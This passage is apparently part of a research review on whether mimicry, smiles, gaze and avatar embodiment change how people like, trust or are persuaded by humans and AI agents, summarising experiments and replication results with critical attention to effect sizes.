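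A mimic also moves, whereas the neutral partner in that experiment barely did. Trzmielewska, Duras and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the Impact of Control Condition Design in Mimicry–Liking Link Research*, tested whether this matters, using seven-minute interviews with 538 Polish students. The median liking score, on a seven-point scale, depended on the interviewer's behaviour as follows:

| What the interviewer did | Median liking |
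|---|---|
| Mimicked the student | 5.86 |
| Moved naturally but at random | 5.71 |
| Had no instructions about movement | 5.71 |
| Snapped their fingers or rotated a pen repeatedly | 5.43 |
| Sat still | 4.79 |

Students liked the mimic significantly more than the still or repetitive interviewer, but not significantly more than the two interviewers who moved normally. Much of the classic effect may therefore be a dislike of people who barely move.

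Earlier research fits this suspicion. Trzmielewska and colleagues pooled 18 comparisons and found a large average effect of 0.85 standard deviations. But a simple average of the figures they list is about 1.0 for the ten comparisons that used only a still partner, and about 0.56 for the seven that used a moving one. Even 0.56 may be too high, because it includes an effect of 0.62 from an experiment whose original result was far from significant (p = 0.64).

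Attempts to repeat the classic findings have had mixed results. *The affiliative consequences of same-race and cross-race mimicry* (Majka, White and colleagues, 2020) could not conclusively reproduce the effect on liking. Among people who had not first been asked to recall being excluded, the effect of mimicry depended on whether the confederate was of the same race. FORRT's *The chameleon effect* lists one replication of the photograph experiment with the two confederates, in which people copied smiles but not foot shaking or face rubbing. In *Experiences of mimicry in eating disorders*, people with and without a history of an eating disorder liked a mimic slightly less, but the reported p-value of 0.034 appears to be one-sided. A conventional two-sided test would give about 0.07.

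There are strong positive results too. An experiment on facial expressions published in 2023 found that mimicry increased liking compared with both control conditions. *The boundary conditions of the liking bias in moral character judgments* reports an experiment in which about 650 people rated a mimic 4.92 out of 7 and a non-mimic 3.66, a gap of about one standard deviation. The participants also learned that the person had behaved morally or immorally in the past, or learned nothing about it. They liked the immoral person less, but mimicry increased their liking for that person about as much as for the others. A con artist could therefore benefit from mimicry even with people who had heard about earlier cons.

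The most famous evidence that mimicry changes what people do, and not just whom they like, comes from restaurants, but it involves words. *Mimicry for money* (van Baaren, 2003) reported that a waitress received larger tips from customers whose orders she repeated word for word. According to ABC News' *Are You a Good Tipper?*, the tips almost doubled. A later study by van Baaren tested whether customers were simply glad to know they had been heard, and found that repeating the order exactly still did better than paraphrasing it or writing it down in front of them. These results don't show that copying a customer's posture would have the same effect.

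Evidence that nonverbal mimicry changes behaviour comes mainly from the laboratory. *The chameleon effect in customer relationship management* summarises a negotiation experiment in which one person in some pairs copied the other's nonverbal behaviour. Those pairs gained more in total, but the extra gains went to the mimic. In a 2008 experiment, people drank more of a new sports drink, and rated it higher, after someone had copied their posture, movements and speech patterns. The effect was stronger when the mimic openly had a stake in the drink's success, so disclosing that interest did not protect them. Research has also linked being copied to helping others. *Psychological Science* has accepted in principle a direct replication of that work, Westfal, Mischkowski and colleagues' *Mimicry and prosocial behavior*.

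Mimicry can also backfire. One experiment found that it made people more willing to deceive the mimic, and another, with only 42 students, linked it to lower self-esteem. A preregistered test reported in *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations* found no effect of an avatar's mimicry on liking, rapport or trust.

### Smiles

Smiles are in one way easier to study than mimicry, because software can hold everything else about a face constant. Eva Krumhuber and colleagues used such software in 2007 to study trust. Participants saw realistic facial animations, each under six seconds long, of people they might play a money game with. Some smiles spread and faded gradually, while others appeared and vanished abruptly. Participants were more likely to choose players with gradual smiles, and more likely to cooperate with them. Participants' ratings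 of how trustworthy each player seemed statistically accounted for the effect on cooperation.

The timing carried no information about how any player would behave, because an animator had set it. The participants were using a rule that might work fairly well among people but fails when someone can set the timing at will.

Another well-known rule is that a real smile reaches the eyes. Psychologists call a smile that combines raised lip corners with raised cheeks a Duchenne smile, after the French neurologist Guillaume Duchenne, and observers generally rate such smiles as more genuine. Krumhuber and Antony Manstead tested the rule in 2009 by filming some people smiling spontaneously at amusing material and others posing smiles. The two groups produced similar numbers of Duchenne smiles. Observers could still tell spontaneous from posed smiles to some extent, and did better with video than with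 stills. Other features, such as asymmetry and how long the smile stayed at its peak, helped them more than the eyes did.

### Gaze and gesture

Andrew Bayliss and colleagues found evidence in 2006 that following another person's gaze to an object can affect how much people like it. Participants sorted pictures of household objects while a face on the screen looked towards some objects and away from others. They responded faster to the objects the face looked at and later said they liked those objects more. Arrows also sped up responses but did not increase liking. In a 2007 follow-up, people liked objects more when a face had looked at them happily than when it had looked at them with disgust. The expression made no difference to how much people liked objects the face had looked away from.

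The effect on liking has not held up well. In 2019 Jason Tipples and Anna Pecchinenda published a preregistered replication with 98 people, about four times as many as in the original. They found a difference in liking of 0.02 standard deviations, compared with 0.94 in the original. The same participants showed a large effect on reaction times, 1.09 standard deviations, so the face was directing their attention. This suggests that shoppers would look at the more expensive vacuum cleaner when the sales robot glances at it, but leaves open whether they would buy it.

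Eye contact is different because it is directed at a particular person. In an American field experiment, researchers asked 114 people for a dime. When the dime was for a phone call, people gave more often to a woman who looked at them, whether or not she also touched them. When it was for chewing gum, people gave more often if the person asking neither looked at nor touched them. A direct look may make a reasonable request seem sincere but a cheeky one seem pushy.

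Frances Chen and colleagues found in 2013 that eye contact can also make people harder to persuade. They first tracked viewers' eyes during videos of speakers on controversial political issues. Viewers who spent more time looking at a speaker's eyes moved less towards the speaker's position. People who look someone in the eye may already be more sceptical, so the researchers then told participants to look at either the eyes or the mouth of speakers they disagreed with. Those who looked at the eyes changed their minds less.

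This contradicts the usual advice to salespeople less directly than it seems, because Chen and colleagues varied where the listener looked, while the field experiment varied where the speaker looked. The requests also differed, since people can give away a dime without changing an opinion. People who expect an argument may treat eye contact as a contest.

Researchers have studied persuasive gestures mostly by describing them. André and colleagues summarise an analysis that classified politicians' gazes by the kind of appeal they made. It classified 67% of the Italian politician Romano Prodi's gazes as displays of competence, compared with 27% of the French politician Ségolène Royal's. Other work they discuss identifies gestures that may convey importance or certainty, such as the ring of thumb and forefinger that some Italian speakers use when making a precise point. None of this work measures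 whether voters changed their minds, so it doesn't show how persuasive these gestures are.

### Altered smiles on video dates

In almost all experiments with confederates, the person performing the cue knows about it, so a confederate told to smile may also speak more warmly or listen more closely. *Aligning the smiles of dating dyads causally increases attraction* (Arias-Sarah, Bedoya and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by using software to alter people's expressions during video calls. The software tracked each person's face and turned the corners of the mouth slightly up or down before the other person saw it. Neither person saw their own altered face.

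The researchers recruited 31 single heterosexual people, with an average age of 22, for real speed dates. Each person had up to four unscripted four-minute conversations, and there were 60 conversations in total. The software increased both people's smiles on one date, reduced both on another, and on the other two increased one person's smile while reducing their partner's. Before each date, participants saw a photograph of their partner and rated how much they expected to want a second date, how much they thought the partner would want one, how good the conversation would be and how much the partner was smiling. They answered the same questions after the date, and the analysis used the change in their ratings.

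People thought their partner was keener to see them again when the software had increased the partner's smile. The difference was about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, after adjusting for how people generally rate others. Their own interest in seeing the partner again was highest when the software had increased both smiles. It was then more than half a standard deviation higher than on dates where the software had increased one smile and reduced the other. Participants also rated the conversation as better when both smiles had been changed in the same direction, even when both had been reduced.

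The researchers had also predicted that seeing a bigger smile would by itself make people more attracted to their partner, but that effect was borderline (p = 0.05). Although participants responded to the altered smiles, they did not rate the altered partners as significantly more or less smiling, and nothing in their conversations or in the interviews afterwards suggested that they had noticed the changes.

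It is less clear how altering a person's smile could affect that person's own feelings, since only the partner saw the change. The partner must have behaved differently in some way. Arias-Sarah and colleagues found no sign that people copied the added smiles. But when men spoke to women whose smiles the software had increased, the resonances in the men's voices that depend partly on mouth shape rose. The women may have heard this as warmth, although the experiment did not test that and women's voices showed no similar change.

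Attraction also did not depend on the two people smiling in time with each other. Their real smiles were most synchronised when the software had reduced both people's smiles, but that was not when they were most attracted to each other. In a separate study, people on real dates wore eye-tracking glasses and body sensors. Smiles, laughter, gaze and the copying of these signals did not predict attraction, but synchrony in heart rate and skin conductance did.

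The dating experiment is the best evidence that a change in expression alone can affect how two people feel about each other, but it is a small study of young people's ratings just after a first meeting. It also changed the overall level of smiling, so we can't tell whether polite, shy or delighted smiles made the difference.

This experiment comes closer to manipulation than anything else in this literature. The software gave people false evidence of a partner's interest to test the effect on attraction. The deception came from whoever controlled the video link, not from either dater. The daters had agreed to take part in an experiment and learned about the alterations afterwards, but a commercial video service could make the same alterations without telling anyone. The false belief could even become partly true, because people liked each other more when the software had increased both their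 smiles.

### Why the cues work

One explanation is that people treat a cue as information about what someone intends. The dating results support this, because seeing a larger smile most clearly affected what people thought their partner wanted. The trust game also supports it, because impressions of trustworthiness accounted for cooperation. The requests for a dime fit too, since the same look had opposite effects depending on the reason for asking.

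Emotional contagion would work more directly. A person who sees a smile would begin to smile and so feel happier, which would make the other person seem more appealing. A 2022 study of nearly 4,000 people in 19 countries did find that copying a smile made them feel somewhat happier, although an earlier test of the idea, in which people held a pen in their teeth, had failed to replicate across 17 laboratories. But the daters did not copy the added smiles, so facial copying cannot easily explain the change in their feelings. A mood might still spread through the voice or the pace of conversation.

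Experiments can isolate attention more cleanly than the other mechanisms. Tipples and Pecchinenda's participants followed the eyes on the screen but showed no preference for what the eyes were looking at. A glance can therefore change which options people consider without making any of them more attractive, which could still matter to a shopper in a hurry.

People can also use their liking for someone as a shortcut when judging advice. *Nonverbal Behavior of Persuasive Sources*, a review of the mechanisms, uses the elaboration likelihood model, a theory in which the effect of a cue depends on how much people are thinking. Someone tired or uninterested may accept advice because the adviser is attractive, while someone thinking hard relies more on the arguments and may correct for a cue that seems to be influencing them improperly. The same cue can therefore help persuasion in one setting and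 harm it in another. The sports drink experiment suggests that this correction is unreliable, because knowing about the mimic's commercial interest did not help people who hadn't noticed the mimicry.

A smile makes a person seem both better disposed and more pleasant, and the existing data cannot show whether people respond to the apparent goodwill or simply like the person more. A statistical link between trust and cooperation does not establish which came first. Researchers could help separate the two explanations by telling some daters beforehand that software controls the smiles they see. If the effect disappeared, people had probably been reading the smile as evidence of interest. If it persisted, they would be responding to a smile they knew to be uninformative, and disclosure would offer little protection.

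### How large, how reliable and how universal?

Segrin's small effects on compliance are a better guide to what people will do than the larger effects in studies of rapport and mimicry, which mostly measure how much people like someone after a few minutes. The finding that people attend to another person's gaze is robust. Several kinds of experiment support the effect of smiles on impressions, though the best causal test had only 31 participants. Mimicry probably makes people more likable than sitting still does, but it may offer little advantage over moving normally. The preference for objects that someone else has looked at may not exist. Even on the simpler question of what makes people imitate one another more or less, *Possibilities of imitation*, by Oomen and Genschow, found that the evidence for most factors was mixed or preliminary.

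Small effects can still matter to someone who talks to enough people. If a certain look raised an offer's acceptance rate from 10% to 11%, no single customer would notice, but a company with a million customers would make 10,000 more sales. Detecting the difference would take thousands of conversations, far more than in any experiment described here, but a popular avatar could easily have that many.

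Most participants in these studies were students, many of them in Europe or North America, and some of the effects depend on culture. In 2013 Hironori Akechi and colleagues compared reactions to eye contact in Finland and Japan. In both countries a direct gaze attracted attention and slowed the heart, but Japanese participants were more likely to see the face looking at them as angry, unpleasant and hard to approach. We would expect this pattern if people use their culture's rules to infer intentions from a look.

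The impression a smile makes also varies between cultures. In a study published in 2016, Kuba Krys and colleagues asked people in 44 cultures to judge smiling and unsmiling faces. In many places people thought a smiling person was more honest and more intelligent, but in some they judged the same person less intelligent when smiling. Smiling also improved ratings of honesty less in societies with more corruption, where people may have learned to question a friendly stranger's motives.

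## Does changing an avatar's expression, gaze or mimicry change what people do?

Researchers can change how an avatar's head moves while keeping its words, voice and face the same, which a human confederate can't reliably do. Any difference in how people respond must then come from the movement.

The experiments measure different responses. Many measure how much people liked the avatar or how much rapport they felt. Some test whether people trusted it or agreed with what it said. A few record choices, such as how much money people handed over or whether they followed the avatar's directions. These results can differ, because someone may like an avatar and still ignore its advice.

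### Copying the listener's head movements

In *Digital Chameleons*, Bailenson and Yee (2005) had 69 students wear a virtual-reality headset while a humanlike agent spent about three minutes arguing for a campus security proposal. For half of the students, the agent repeated their own head movements four seconds later, and for the rest it replayed those of a different student. Both versions therefore moved naturally, which many experiments with human mimics had failed to ensure.

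The mimicking agent persuaded students more, and they rated its character more highly. They also looked at it more, according to Bailenson in *Transformed Social Interaction in Collaborative Virtual Environments*. Only eight students noticed the copying, and the researchers left them out of the analysis.

The researchers measured these effects by asking students afterwards for their opinions and impressions. The students didn't have to vote for the proposal or give anything up for it. But a student's own head movements are no evidence for or against a security policy, so if copying them won agreement, the agent came close to manipulating its listeners. The British Psychological Society (BPS) reported that the researchers thought digital mimicry could be used to manipulate people as well as persuade them.

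People are bad at recognising their own movements when a computer agent copies them. In *Detecting digital chameleons*, Bailenson, Yee and colleagues (2008) asked people to tell a human partner from a computer agent when the only clue was one simple kind of movement. When the agent copied them, they did worse than chance and tended to take the agent for the human. In a second experiment, people noticed copying more often when the agent moved like a mirror image than when it copied them in other ways.

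The direction of the copying may also affect how people feel about it. If someone tilts their head to the left, a mirror-image mimic tilts to its own right, while an anatomical mimic tilts to its own left. *The Reverse-Chameleon Effect*, an abstract about conversations with a virtual human that copied people after two seconds, reports that anatomical mimicry had negative social effects, whereas mirror-image mimicry is known for positive ones. If both results hold, a designer who wants people to like an agent has to use mirror-image mimicry, the form people are most likely to notice.

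### What replicated and what did not

Two later projects at University College London tested whether the effects extend to trust and behaviour. The first, Hale, Pan and Hamilton's *Using Interactive Virtual Characters in Social Neuroscience*, stayed fairly close to the original design. In one experiment, 36 women listened to persuasive speeches by two virtual characters, which gestured, smiled and frowned as they spoke. One character copied the listener's head and upper-body movements with a four-second delay, and the other replayed someone else's movements. The women rated their rapport with each character and their trust in it, then played ten rounds of an investment game with each, in which the amount a player hands over is a measure of trust.

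Among the 27 women who had not noticed the copying, mimicry made no significant difference to rapport, stated trust or the amount invested. A second experiment replaced the speeches with turns at describing photographs, and mimicry again increased neither stated trust nor the amount invested. People reported more rapport with one character than the other because of how it looked, but the difference in the amount invested was not significant (p = 0.07). That analysis included only 17 people, too few to rule out a modest effect.

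In both experiments, people's stated trust in a character did not correlate significantly with how much money they gave it. Trust questionnaires may therefore be a poor guide to what an avatar can get people to do.

Joanna Hale and Antonia Hamilton followed this with two larger studies, reported in 2016 in *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations*. Participants again took turns with avatars to describe photographs. The first study compared avatars that copied participants after one second with avatars that copied them after three. Eleven of 36 people noticed the copying at one second, but only one of 26 did at three seconds.

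The researchers analysed 50 people who had not noticed the mimicry. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated their rapport with the mimicking avatar at 0.69 and with the other at 0.63 (p = 0.02). Mimicry had no significant effect on stated trust, on how similar the avatar seemed or on how smoothly the conversation went. When a study measures several outcomes, one is fairly likely to be statistically significant by chance, and the rapport result would not have remained significant after a standard correction for this.

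For the second study, Hale and Hamilton preregistered their methods and analysis. They recruited people who identified strongly as European or East Asian, and each person met four avatars, two of each apparent background. One avatar in each pair copied the person's movements after three seconds. The participants later walked through a virtual maze, where they could approach an avatar for advice and then follow the advice or ignore it. Averaged over the two backgrounds, the results for people who had not noticed the copying were:

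| Outcome | Mimicking avatars | Other avatars | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking (0 to 1) | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| Rapport (0 to 1) | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Stated trust (0 to 1) | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| How often people approached the avatar | 83% | 82% | 0.67 |
| How often people followed its advice | 63% | 62.5% | 0.85 |

The increase in rapport had disappeared, and sharing a background with the avatar made no difference either. The closest thing to an effect was a small rise in the trust people reported, but they followed the mimicking avatars' advice no more often.

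A Bayes factor measures how much more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under another. In the first study, the rapport data were about three times as likely if mimicry had an effect as if it had none. In the second study, they were almost four times as likely if mimicry had no effect. The two results nearly cancel out, but the second deserves more weight because the researchers had decided on the analysis in advance.

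The second study may also have been less sensitive than it appears. Hale and Hamilton calculated that 40 people gave them a 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in their first study. A rough calculation from the first study's test statistic gives a chance of between 50% and 85%, depending on how much sensitivity the study gained by having each person meet two avatars of each kind. So a small effect on liking or trust is still possible, though a large one looks unlikely.

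The later studies don't directly contradict the best-known finding of *Digital Chameleons*. Bailenson and Yee asked whether listeners agreed with an argument, while the later studies asked about the character and recorded investments or responses to advice. Mimicry weakly improved impressions of the agent in one test but not in a stricter one, and no effects on trust or behaviour appeared. The evidence that mimicry makes an argument more convincing still comes mainly from the 2005 experiment.

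All these analyses exclude people who noticed the mimicry, who made up 26% and 38% of participants in the 2015 experiments. Excluding them is reasonable for studying how unnoticed mimicry works, but an operator's customers would include people who notice, and some of them might be put off. The average effect on real users could therefore be smaller than in even the positive studies.

In *Trusting digital chameleons* (Verberne, Ham and colleagues, 2013), participants played an investment game and a route-planning game with virtual agents. Mimicry increased liking and trust in the route-planning game but not in the investment game. People may be more willing to trust an agreeable agent with directions than with money. But Hale and Hamilton, reviewing the same research, describe the difference as one between two avatars, so the avatars' appearance could also explain it.

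Nodding may work better than copying. In *Nonverbal Communication in Virtual Reality*, Aburumman, Gillies and colleagues gave a virtual human two kinds of nod, copies of the participant's nods and fast nods, and report a positive effect of naturalistic nodding. Speakers can see from a well-timed nod that someone is following them, which they can't see from a copied tilt of the head.

### One speaker who looks at everyone

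A speaker who looks at one listener 65% of the time has at most 35% left for everyone else. Shared virtual reality removes this limit because each listener's headset draws its own picture of the speaker. Software can show each listener the speaker's head turned towards them, so that they all feel they have the speaker's full attention.

Bailenson describes three projects that tested this. In each, a presenter read a passage to two listeners of the presenter's own gender, and all three wore headsets. The avatar represented the human presenter, not an AI system, but software controlled where it appeared to look. Sometimes the software showed the presenter's real head movements, and sometimes it made the avatar look at both listeners all the time. No listener realised that the constant gaze was artificial. Under constant gaze, listeners looked back at the presenter more often and found the passage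 more persuasive, women more than men.

*Transformed social interaction, augmented gaze, and social influence in immersive virtual environments* (Bailenson, Beall and colleagues, 2005) reports one of these experiments in more detail. The experiment also included a condition in which the presenter seemed to look at neither listener. Women agreed with the message more under constant gaze than under the other conditions. Men remembered more of the passage than women did. An effect found in only one gender needs to be replicated, because testing men and women separately makes a chance result more likely.

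Chen and colleagues found that looking a human speaker in the eye made listeners who disagreed harder to persuade. Constant gaze seems to have had the opposite effect on the women in virtual reality. The difference may be due to the topics, the listeners' prior views, or a digital figure's stare being less of a challenge than a person's. The experiments measured agreement with a passage and did not test whether listeners would sign, buy or donate anything.

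The technique can extend to other cues. Bailenson imagines a teacher who smiles at students who learn better from a cheerful face and looks serious to the rest. An AI agent addressing a group could do the same, and no one in the audience would see the expressions shown to the others.

### A candidate with the voter's face

Software can also change whose face people see. In an early experiment, Bailenson and his colleagues showed undergraduates a photograph of an unfamiliar politician who was supposedly running for office in California. For some students, the researchers had blended the politician's face with the student's own. Under various conditions, these students were more likely to say they would vote for the politician.

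Bailenson, Iyengar and colleagues (2008), in *Facial similarity between voters and candidates causes influence*, extended this to more than 1,000 American voters in three studies. Before Florida's 2006 election for governor, voters from other states who did not know the candidates, Charlie Crist and Jim Davis, strongly preferred the one whose photograph had been blended with their own, and did not notice the blending. A week before the 2004 presidential election, the researchers did the same with George W. Bush and John Kerry. Strong partisans did not change their preference, but weak partisans and independents leaned towards the candidate made to resemble them.

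The third study used politicians who might run for president in 2008. Party and policy mattered far more than a candidate's resemblance to the voter, which had a noticeable effect only for the less familiar candidates. Good Authority's *Do voters choose candidates who look like them* argued that the findings show important limits on how much a candidate's appearance can affect an election. The experiments recorded stated preferences about altered photographs, not real votes.

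Blending faces changes appearance rather than expression, gaze or gesture. It still matters for avatars because a system with access to a user's camera could make its avatar's face resemble the user's. The politicians' case suggests that this would work best when people know little else about the speaker, which is often true when they have just met an avatar.

### Smiles, anger and offers of money

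The ultimatum game gives researchers a real choice to measure. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Rejecting always costs that player money, yet people often reject offers they consider unfair.

In *Persuaded by the Machine*, Harjunen, Spapé and colleagues had students in Finland play this game in virtual reality with eight algorithm-controlled agents. Before each offer to split €20, the agent looked happy, neutral or angry for 1.7 seconds. In some rounds it also reached out and touched the participant's hand, and a glove applied pressure on contact. Participants could earn up to €35 on top of their fee, depending on how they played. They accepted about 20% of very unfair offers, which gave them €2 to €6, and 94% of equal ones.

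According to the paper's summary, people accepted unfair offers more often from agents that smiled or touched them. But the smiling faces were compared with angry ones, and neutral faces also led to more acceptance than angry ones. The planned tests did not compare happy with neutral faces, so the experiment does not show that smiling increased acceptance more than a neutral expression did.

The effect was larger for equal offers than for very unfair ones. Compared with an angry face, a happy or neutral one multiplied the odds of acceptance by up to 4.8 for equal offers and by at most 1.6 for very unfair ones. A 1.6-fold increase in the odds would raise acceptance from, say, 17% to 25%. Participants mostly seem to have punished agents that looked angry, even when the offer was good. Harjunen and colleagues also suggest this explanation and call it retaliation. Participants therefore ended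 up with less money when the agent looked angry than when it looked friendly.

Touch with pressure from the glove raised the odds of accepting a very unfair offer by about a fifth, a change in probability from roughly 20% to 23%. Seeing the agent reach out without feeling the touch had no significant effect overall. Participants' hearts slowed more after unfair offers, but neither touch nor expression changed that response, so there was no sign in the heart data that the cues made unfairness feel less unpleasant.

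Touch had more effect on people who were less sensitive to injustice or less excited by rewards. An angry face made people who are sensitive to threats especially likely to reject a very unfair offer. The researchers tested many such combinations without making precise predictions, so these differences need confirmation. They also excluded nine people who had accepted more than 95% of all offers. The face these people saw made little difference to their decisions, so including them would probably make the average effect smaller than it was for the 56 people analysed.

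The agents' expressions clearly changed what people did in this experiment, but it did not measure whether people liked or trusted the agents. So it is hard to tell whether they refused offers because they disliked the agent or because they took its anger as a sign of how it would behave.

### Reading an agent's goals from its face

Research by the computer scientist Celso de Melo, with Peter Carnevale, Jonathan Gratch and others, supports the second explanation. Much of it used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. In one experiment, published in 2011, two agents chose their moves by the same rule and differed only in their emotional displays. One looked pleased when both players cooperated, and the other looked pleased when it came out ahead. People cooperated more with the first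 agent, although they couldn't predict its next move from its face.

De Melo and his colleagues explain this by arguing that viewers infer a player's goals from the player's emotions, since an emotion reflects how an event bears on someone's goals. A player who looks sorry after winning at your expense probably did not want to exploit you, while one who smiles is likely to do it again.

Five experiments published in 2014 tested this account. People responded more negatively to the same smile from a competitive player than from a cooperative one, so its effect did not come from warmth alone. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the facial displays with written statements of what the emotion implied, such as whether the player was satisfied with the outcome and who was to blame for it. The text affected people's decisions as much as the faces did. Statistical analyses suggested that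 the displays changed what people expected the other player to do by changing their beliefs about how that player saw the outcome.

Anger can also win concessions. In a 2011 study by de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch, people negotiating over several issues conceded more to a computer agent that expressed anger than to one that expressed happiness, even though they knew it was a computer. Again, it made no difference whether the agent expressed the emotion in its face or in text. Anger led to rejections in the ultimatum game, but that game rewards different responses. A negotiator who thinks an angry opponent is near its limit has reason to offer more, while someone facing a final offer can only take the money or punish the other side.

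In a 2015 study by de Melo, Gratch and Carnevale, cited by Harjunen and colleagues, an agent's cooperative expressions had a much stronger effect when people thought a human controlled the agent. A realistic avatar may gain some of that extra influence if people are unsure whether they are talking to a person.

Under this account, an operator could easily manipulate customers with false displays. If customers treat an agent's disappointment as evidence of what it will accept, the operator can make the agent look disappointed at every offer, however profitable. A customer could reason soundly from that evidence and still get a worse price.

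### Agents that hold a conversation

The agents in the experiments above gave prepared speeches, described photographs or made moves in games. Systems built on language models can answer whatever a person says, which might make their nonverbal cues more convincing or might make people focus mainly on the words.

In the Michigan State University doctoral dissertation *Large Language Model (LLM)-Based Health Coaches in Virtual Reality (VR)*, Lim (2025) followed 30 people through six short coaching sessions about their health goals. Ten talked with a coach that made eye contact, smiled while listening and gestured while speaking. Another ten had a coach that used the same language model, GPT-4o, but looked slightly downwards and kept its arms at its sides. The other ten used a text chatbot, so the comparison between the two nonverbal styles includes only 20 people.

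Clients looked at the livelier coach far more. In the first two sessions, it accounted for 77% of the objects that clients' eyes landed on, compared with 29% for the still coach. Yet its clients did not report more rapport. Their average rating was 5.07 out of 7, compared with 5.6 among the still coach's clients, and the difference was not significant. They also did not sound more positive in their words or tone of voice. The coach's behaviour also had no significant effect on whether clients intended to work on their goals or thought the coach's advice would help.

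Clients found the sessions more helpful as the weeks went on, but this improvement did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.52), although Lim describes it as more pronounced with the livelier coach. People who felt more rapport were more likely to recommend the coach, so rapport may matter to an operator, but the smiles and gestures did not produce it here. With ten people in each group, the experiment could only have detected a large effect.

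Gomez, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Listening and Mirroring*, separately varied how an AI counsellor spoke and whether it mimicked people. Twenty people each had four conversations with the counsellor in virtual reality, in which it asked moderately personal questions. In two of the conversations, it reflected people's feelings back to them and referred to details they had mentioned. In the other two, it stayed neutral and professional. It mimicked the person in one conversation of each kind, copying smiles, lowered brows, head tilts and slouching after about two to four seconds.

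| Counsellor | Empathy score without mimicry | Empathy score with mimicry |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral words | 42.0 | 46.8 |
| Attentive words | 50.9 | 51.7 |

Attentive words significantly raised the empathy people perceived (p = 0.013), but mimicry had no significant effect on perceived empathy (p = 0.27) or on how positively people rated the counsellor overall. Mimicry may have made the counsellor seem more human, but the result fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.052). The experiment did not measure trust or choices.

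Even the hint of an effect on how human the counsellor seemed has a simpler explanation than mimicry. Without mimicry, the counsellor sat in a neutral idle pose, so people were comparing a figure that responded with one that barely did. Many studies of human mimicry have the same weakness.

Gomez and colleagues also found that women who had been mimicked for longer rated the counsellor higher. This is weak evidence, because the counsellor could copy the women only when they smiled, tilted their heads or slouched, and those who smiled more may already have been enjoying the conversation. The analysis also seems to have treated each woman's two mimicry sessions as coming from different people.

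Participants' comments show that clumsy behaviour easily cancels out a friendly manner. Several complained that the counsellor interrupted them when they paused to think. One liked its inviting posture, while another found its first head movement eerie and contrived. A full-duplex system such as Emma's may avoid some of these faults, so the results could underestimate what current avatars can do.

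### From attention to choices

Attention is the easiest thing for an avatar to change. People looked more at an agent that mimicked them, a speaker who never looked away and a coach that made eye contact. But this attention did not reliably lead to rapport, and when mimicry did make people like an agent more, their investments and willingness to follow advice mostly stayed the same. The evidence that mimicry or gaze persuades people comes from questionnaires about a single speech or passage.

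Expressions changed behaviour most clearly in bargaining games, where people used them to judge what the other player wanted. People could also learn this from text, and in the counselling study words had more effect than mimicry. This suggests that an avatar's face influences decisions mainly by giving people information, and only weakly by making them like the avatar. An avatar that looks disappointed by a fair offer may therefore affect a negotiation more than one that copies the customer's posture. Neither Lim nor Gomez and colleagues gave people a decision with money at stake, so nobody has yet tested this with an agent that can also argue its case.

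## Does giving a language model a face make it more persuasive?

Language models can already persuade people in plain text, so the question for embodied agents is how much a face adds. Experiments that vary a single cue can't show this, because an avatar also has a voice and an apparent age and gender, and it delivers information more slowly than a chatbot. Researchers have therefore also compared text, voice, avatars and human speakers as whole formats.

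### What text achieves on its own

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human who was trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which kind of partner they had. Compared with a neutral chat about something else, agreement rose by these amounts:

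| Persuader | Average rise in agreement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions, who had cash incentives and about eight hours of paid research time. Eight more hours of practice with the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results.

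The AI systems seem to have won by supplying more information. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the number of such claims correlated closely with how much people changed their views. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could rarely tell them apart. A chatbot can therefore mislead people on a large scale without any nonverbal cues.

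In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person compared with a neutral chat, and professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence. These effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and there was no detectable effect when people made a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

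A change of format can make a language model much more persuasive even without a face. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared having a conversation with an AI to reading a fixed message written by AI. Conversation was 41% more persuasive with one model and 52% more with another.

### Seeing the speaker

Much of the evidence on what a visible speaker adds comes from ordinary video. In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) used 72 clips, including political advertisements and popular YouTube videos about COVID-19. For each message, the 7,609 American participants watched the clip, read a detailed transcript that also described the main visuals, or saw nothing.

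Compared with text, video made people more confident that the events in the clip had really happened, by 0.26 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.28 in the other. It had much less effect on whether they agreed with the message, increasing agreement by 0.08 and 0.11 standard deviations more than text did. A gain of 0.1 would move an average person from the 50th percentile of agreement to about the 54th. This is small, but text increased agreement by only 0.07 and 0.14 compared with seeing nothing, so up to about half of a video's total effect came from something other than the information in it.

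That extra effect can't all be due to faces, since the clips also had voices, editing and pictures of events. The gain in belief also doesn't carry over easily to an avatar, which usually gives advice rather than showing footage of something that happened. AI-generated video may not even stir more emotion than text. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) predicted that an AI-generated video would produce stronger emotional responses than written versions of the same scenario, but the video did not produce the strongest responses.

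A speaker on video can also show that they are listening. *Listen for a change?*, by Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, tested the common belief that people are easier to persuade once they feel heard. Hackenburg and colleagues report that, in this study, adding attentive, nonjudgmental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive. The persuaders were human, so stiff animation can't explain the result. Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Does Listening Really Change Minds?* concludes that what someone says may matter more than how empathetically they say it. This fits the AI counselling experiment, which did not measure persuasion but found that attentive words raised perceived empathy and mimicry did not.

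### Text, voice and avatar compared directly

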